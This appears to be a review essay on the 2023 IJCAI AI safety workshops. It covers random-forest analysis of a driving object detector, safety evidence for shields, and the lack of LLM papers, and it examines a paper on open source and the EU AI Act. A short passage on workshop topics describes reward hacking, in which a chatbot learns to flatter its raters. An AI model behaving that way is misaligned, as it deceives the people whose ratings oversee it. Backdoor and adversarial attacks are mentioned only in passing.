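In *AI for Safety*, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) use one learned model to analyse the weaknesses of another, whereas most research on machine learning and safety is about how to show that a learned model is safe. All three worked at Fraunhofer IKS, and their case study concerns automated driving. *Safety Assessment* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, analysed YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in camera images.

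The model used for the analysis is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups of similar ones through a series of simple questions, such as whether an object is more than 40 metres away. It then makes a prediction for each group, for instance of how reliable the detector is there, and the forest combines the predictions of its trees. An engineer can read the questions, unlike the inside of a neural network, and see that a group with poor results contains, say, small and distant objects in the dark.

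Kurzidem and colleagues connect these groups to concepts that car engineers already use. When all the cases in a group behave alike, an engineer may be able to identify a technical limitation and assign it to an "equivalence class". This term, used in ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, means a set of situations that can be treated as one for testing.

Groups with no such clear pattern are harder to interpret. They may point to an unknown unknown, a term the paper takes from ISO 21448, a standard for dangers that arise when nothing has broken. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them in advance, and explicitly covers those that are both unknown and unsafe. Rajendran and colleagues' paper on active learning used the same term for an input that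 a classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

To find the cause, the analyst checks separately whether the forest lacks an important input feature, whether the data are too sparse or uneven, and whether the model itself is inadequate. By eliminating these one at a time, Kurzidem and colleagues found that their forest was missing the input feature "fog density".

The result is sensible but modest, because engineers already know that fog interferes with cameras, and fog was missing only from the forest. Elimination can show that some feature is missing, but a person still has to guess which one, and that is much harder if nobody has thought of it. The forest also only approximates the system under analysis, so a gap found in the forest may not exist in the detector.

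### From a grid or a case study to a real machine

None of the three papers guarantees that a machine will behave safely. Zhang and Sjölund's guarantee covers only the search for an action, and the Fear Field paper leaves formal safety guarantees to future work. Even the proofs for ordinary shields assume that the model of the dynamics is correct.

Simulations, like the image benchmarks for classifiers, are better at exposing weaknesses than at showing that a system is safe. Evidence of safety applies to a real machine only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. In Frozen Lake, for example, the shield has a list of every hole, and the same action always has the same effect. The simulated water tanks have no rim, so the water level can rise without limit.

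Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues suggest a driverless warehouse vehicle with changing wheel grip as the next test. At their measured rate, a vehicle that made one decision a second would reach an unsafe state about every 16 hours. The real rate of unsafe states could be lower, because warehouse floors seldom change so abruptly, or higher, because people walk about and sensors fail. The experiment covers only what the paper calls nominal safety, meaning whether the control logic makes safe decisions. Functional safety also includes hardware and software failures.

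Testing the vehicle itself would help, but ruling out rare accidents takes a very long time. A machine would have to run for about 300,000 hours without an accident to support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than one per 100,000 hours. Engineers therefore combine test results with other evidence in a structured argument. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers need evidence from requirements, system design, datasets, tests, safeguards during operation and monitoring after release, according to the trade publication All About Industries.

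A shield could serve as one of those safeguards, and a readable forest could support the analysis of hazards. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* similarly concludes that explanation methods in medicine are valuable in a safety case but "not sufficient in themselves". For cars, the type of explanation matters too. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi (2026) examined four safety publications and found that ISO/PAS 8800 includes a model of cause-and-effect chains and lists causal and counterfactual techniques for analysis. A random forest finds correlations, so if it links fog with poor detection, the engineer still has to vary the fog while holding the light, distance and traffic constant to learn whether fog is the cause.

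## Large language models in the call, the talks and the papers

The joint workshop met less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Only one of its nine published papers is mainly about general-purpose AI, meaning models such as LLMs that can be used for many tasks they were not built for, and that paper deals with European law. None of the nine reports an experiment on an LLM.

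### What the organisers asked for

The 2023 call from AISafety does not mention language models or generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). But several of its 18 topics are problems that researchers now study in LLMs. Besides corrigibility (accepting correction), they include:

- The safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across the full range of intellectual work.
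- Reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what its designers wanted.
- Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check.

These terms are older than ChatGPT, and early work on them was mostly about RL agents, but they also apply to chatbots. For example, a chatbot trained on human ratings may learn to flatter its raters, which is a form of reward hacking. The organisers also said their list was not exhaustive, so a paper on LLM safety would have been eligible.

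The Safe RL Workshop did not mention language models either. It suggested ten topics and named aerospace, power systems and robotics among the applications. Yet ChatGPT was partly a product of RL. OpenAI had people compare the model's answers, then trained it to produce the kind they preferred. One of the ten topics, building "safety, social norms, and user preferences" into an agent's behaviour, describes this training quite well.

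In 2024, the AISafety organisers mentioned LLMs in the opening paragraph of their call, warning that these and other AI techniques might compromise human values through "harmful or untruthful responses". They also added the question "How to safeguard GenAI/LLMs/ML?" In 2023 they had described the danger as coming from machines that interact with the physical world, but they now wrote "the physical world and humans", which also covers chatbots. The list of topics grew to 21. One addition was about complying with recent AI regulations and standards, but none was specifically about language models.

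### The talks

No list of the keynote and invited speakers in Macao has turned up, so it is unclear whether any of them spoke about language models.

The same core group had already put advanced AI on the programme of SafeAI in Washington in February 2023. The summary by Pedroza and colleagues lists a panel called "On Artificial General Intelligence and AI Alignment". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The panellists were Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley and Song-Chun Zhu, who worked at two Beijing universities and BIGAI, a general AI research institute in the city. A second panel covered Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry, and one of the two invited talks was about driverless regional trains. The 28 accepted papers were mostly about other kinds of systems, and none mentions language models in its title.

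The main conference in Macao gave more attention to the new models. Of the nine keynotes IJCAI lists, three have titles that refer to generative, language or foundation models. Two were about safety. Pascale Fung spoke on "Safer Generative ConvAI", and Pin-Yu Chen on evaluating and improving the robustness and safety of foundation models. In the third, Noam Brown presented CICERO, which combines a language model with strategic reasoning to play the board game Diplomacy.

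### The paper on open source and the AI Act

The only published paper centred on these models is *An open source perspective on AI and alignment with the EU AI Act*, by Calanzone, Coppari and colleagues (2023). Three of the five authors were computer science students at the University of Trento in Italy, and the other two were in its law faculty. "Alignment" in the title means compliance with the law, not the alignment problem that the Washington panel discussed.

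The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. In the summer of 2023 it was still a draft, and the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament each had their own version. The Commission's version sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for a list of high-risk ones. Most other systems had few or no obligations.

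Calanzone and colleagues saw a problem in how this scheme assigns risk. The draft based a system's risk level on its "intended purpose", as declared by its provider. This works for software that screens job applications, but an LLM can screen applications, write poems or answer medical questions, and its maker may intend none of these in particular. The researchers feared that the companies building products on such models would then have to prove compliance. Many of these companies are small and cannot inspect a model that they rent from a large company.

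They argued that open source could help with this. Their case has three steps:

1. Many products will be built on a few general-purpose models, so a bias in one model can spread to all the products that depend on it.
2. Outsiders cannot properly check closed models such as GPT-4, because their owners do not release the code, the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or full documentation of the data.
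3. Open research groups already publish models, datasets and testing tools. They have also developed standard forms of documentation, such as model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and how well it performed in tests. These match much of what the draft Act required.

The authors concluded that lawmakers and open research groups wanted largely the same things and should develop technical standards together.

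### How open the open models were

The paper examines how developers share their models by counting licences on Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing AI models. On 18 June 2023 the site held 233,601 models, of which about 29% had a licence.

| Licence | Share of all models | Approximate number | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | 14% | 32,700 | Use, change and redistribute freely |
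| MIT | 6% | 14,000 | Similar to Apache 2.0 |
| OpenRAIL-M | 3% | 7,000 | Free use, but certain uses are banned and the bans must be passed on |
| Other licences | 6% | 14,000 | Various |
| None | 71% | 165,900 | No permission stated |

The last row is a problem for the argument because copyright law generally doesn't allow people to reuse a work without a licence, even if anyone can download it. Most of the models on the site were therefore available but not open source in the legal sense. OpenRAIL-M doesn't meet the usual definition of open source either, because that definition requires a licence to allow use for any purpose.

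The count gives every model equal weight, from a student's abandoned experiment to a model with millions of users. Popular models may well have had licences more often. The figures therefore show what people uploaded, and are a poor guide to which models companies were building on.

Calanzone and colleagues also criticised the existing licences. If each publisher writes its own list of banned uses, the terms of two models may make it illegal to combine them. One licence, BigScience RAIL, obliged users to install updates, and an update could make a model worse at the task a company used it for. They proposed a single permissive licence that would take its only restrictions on use from established codes, such as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and would make models easier to trace. They wanted public institutions to validate the licence so that its terms could be enforced.

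This would make the terms clearer, but a licence mainly restrains people who can be identified and sued. A reference to fundamental rights is unlikely to deter someone who downloads a model to commit fraud.

### Does openness make AI safer?

The paper calls open collaboration "ideal" for research on robustness, reliability and safety, but offers no measurements comparing open and closed models. The case for openness is that outsiders who have a model's parameters can look for hidden weaknesses, repeat the developer's tests and try out defences without anyone's permission. Much of the research in the same proceedings would be impossible without this kind of access. An attack such as PGD, for example, needs a classifier's internal calculations, although randomised smoothing can work without them.

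Attackers benefit from the same access. For instance, Yang and colleagues' backdoor attack relied on a version of the target model, which is easy to get if the model is open. An open release is also hard to undo because copies stay in circulation, and users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. The owner of a closed model, by contrast, can block a user or correct a fault for everyone at once. The paper discusses disinformation and other misuse of language models, but not how an open release changes what a developer can do about it.

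One of the paper's examples is LAION-5B, an open collection of 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. According to the paper, its makers had removed images that appeared harmful but could not guarantee that the rest were safe. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection included links to child sexual abuse material, and LAION took it offline. Outside researchers could discover this because the collection was public. But anyone who had already downloaded it still had it, and developers had already trained image generators on it.

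Whether openness helps therefore depends on the danger. Inspection is valuable for finding bias in a model that a city council uses to sort benefit claims, and an attacker gains little from access to it. The loss of control matters much more if a model could help someone break into computer systems. The paper presents openness as a general good without drawing this distinction.

### The proposed amendments and the final Act

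Calanzone and colleagues proposed four additions to the draft EU AI Act. The final Act, adopted in 2024, includes none of the four as proposed.

| Proposed addition | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Article 3(1a): defines foundation models as "AI systems classified as general-purpose" | Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks |
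| Article 3(2a): defines a general-purpose technology as a new method of producing and inventing with a long-lasting effect on the whole economy, such as electricity | No such category |
| Article 55b: when public bodies adopt general-purpose AI for high-risk uses, they must give priority to open source | No such priority |
| Annex IV(2)(dd): makes documentation of data compulsory for foundation models, and for any system whose purpose involves people | Annex IV still requires it only "where relevant", but Annex XI asks the makers of general-purpose models for similar information |

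The two definitions would have been hard to apply. The first does not specify how general a system must be to count as general-purpose. The second comes from economics, where it describes inventions whose importance is clear in hindsight, but a regulator in 2023 could not have tested whether a new model would have an effect like that of electricity.

Article 55b was the most ambitious of the four. It would have applied only to general-purpose systems in the Act's high-risk areas, which include education, employment and policing. The stated reason for preferring open source was to reduce costs, although one would expect safety to come first in these areas. The saving is uncertain because an open model is free to download but still needs computers and skilled staff to run it. A public body could choose a closed system if it had proved better in "accuracy, transparency or security", but would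 have to explain its choice in writing. Because an advantage in any one of the three was enough, a closed model with slightly higher accuracy would qualify, and public bodies might have ended up justifying closed systems more often than adopting open ones.

The proposed change to Annex IV was more practical. The draft's list of technical documents included a description of the training data only "where relevant", so providers could leave it out. The proposal would have required the description for the systems most likely to affect people.

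The paper called for thorough documentation to be mandatory for open models, but the final Act exempts most of them from its documentation rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, the makers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Open models are exempt from both duties only if they have a free and open-source licence and their parameters are public, along with information on their architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Even exempt developers must have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

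This exemption could add to the burden that the authors feared small companies would face. A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model must still document its own system, but the model's maker may not have to give it detailed information. The company can test the model itself if it has the skills. Models with no licence, which made up 71% of those in the authors' count, do not qualify for the exemption, though many of them are probably too narrow to be considered general-purpose anyway.

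The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those makers a year later. Most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Annex IV, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring and education. That proposal did not include a preference for open source in the public sector either.

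### Why there was only one such paper

One explanation is that the organisers were slow to respond. By the submission deadline in May, ChatGPT had been public for five and a half months and GPT-4 for two. When the organisers extended that deadline, they could also have revised the call. Papers could include new developments until shortly before final versions were due. Calanzone and colleagues mention the European Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023, and they dated their count of models 18 June, one day before the due date.

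The other explanation is that the conference timetable left little time for work on LLMs. IJCAI required workshop proposals, including a list of topics, by 3 February 2023, nine weeks after ChatGPT came out and more than five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Adding a sentence to a legal argument in June is also much easier than starting new experiments. A team that turned to LLMs in January would have had about four months to design a study, run it and write it up.

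Researchers could also submit work on LLMs to a dedicated symposium, which IJCAI lists in *Workshops*. Its organisers circulated *Call for Papers丨第一届LLM@IJCAI'23 Symposium* in Chinese and English, and it covered many of the same topics as AISafety. They opened by naming ChatGPT and GPT-4 and asked how to make such models fair, safe, private, explainable and controllable. Their topics included human oversight, security risks, biased output and the detection of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

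Authors had to choose between the two events because the symposium's organisers did not allow the same paper to go to more than one IJCAI workshop or symposium. The symposium's deadline was 3 June, two days before AISafety had promised its decisions, so authors could not wait for a rejection from AISafety and then try the symposium. The audience also had to choose, since IJCAI scheduled both events for the whole of 21 August. In a post collected by AIhub (2023), IJCAI reported a "full house" for a symposium keynote by Yuxiao Dong of Tsinghua University on the GLM family of language models.

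The symposium probably drew some papers away from AISafety, although it is unclear how many of the symposium's papers were about safety. It also makes the timetable a weaker excuse for AISafety's call. The symposium's organisers must have written their call after GPT-4 came out in mid-March, so AISafety could have added a line on language models to its own by May. The timetable is still a fair explanation for the papers, because too few researchers may have been able to finish good experiments by then.

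The 2024 workshop is a rough test of how much the missing line mattered, because its call named LLMs, though authors had also had another year to work on them. Pedroza and colleagues list eight accepted papers, two of them in a session on the safety of generative AI. One used the internal features of language models to detect text unlike their training data, much as the Macao papers had done with images. The other studied how prompts affect attempts to tell AI-written text from human writing. The remaining six covered subjects such as autonomous vehicles, adversarial attacks and noisy labels, and the two keynotes were about certifying AI in aviation and the Confiance.ai programme.

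The change from one paper in nine to two in eight is too small to prove anything, and some authors in either year may have left their papers out of the proceedings. But if the wording of the call had been the main obstacle in 2023, the share would probably have risen more once the organisers changed it. The series had developed around safety engineering, and in both years most of its authors worked on systems for perception, classification or steering.
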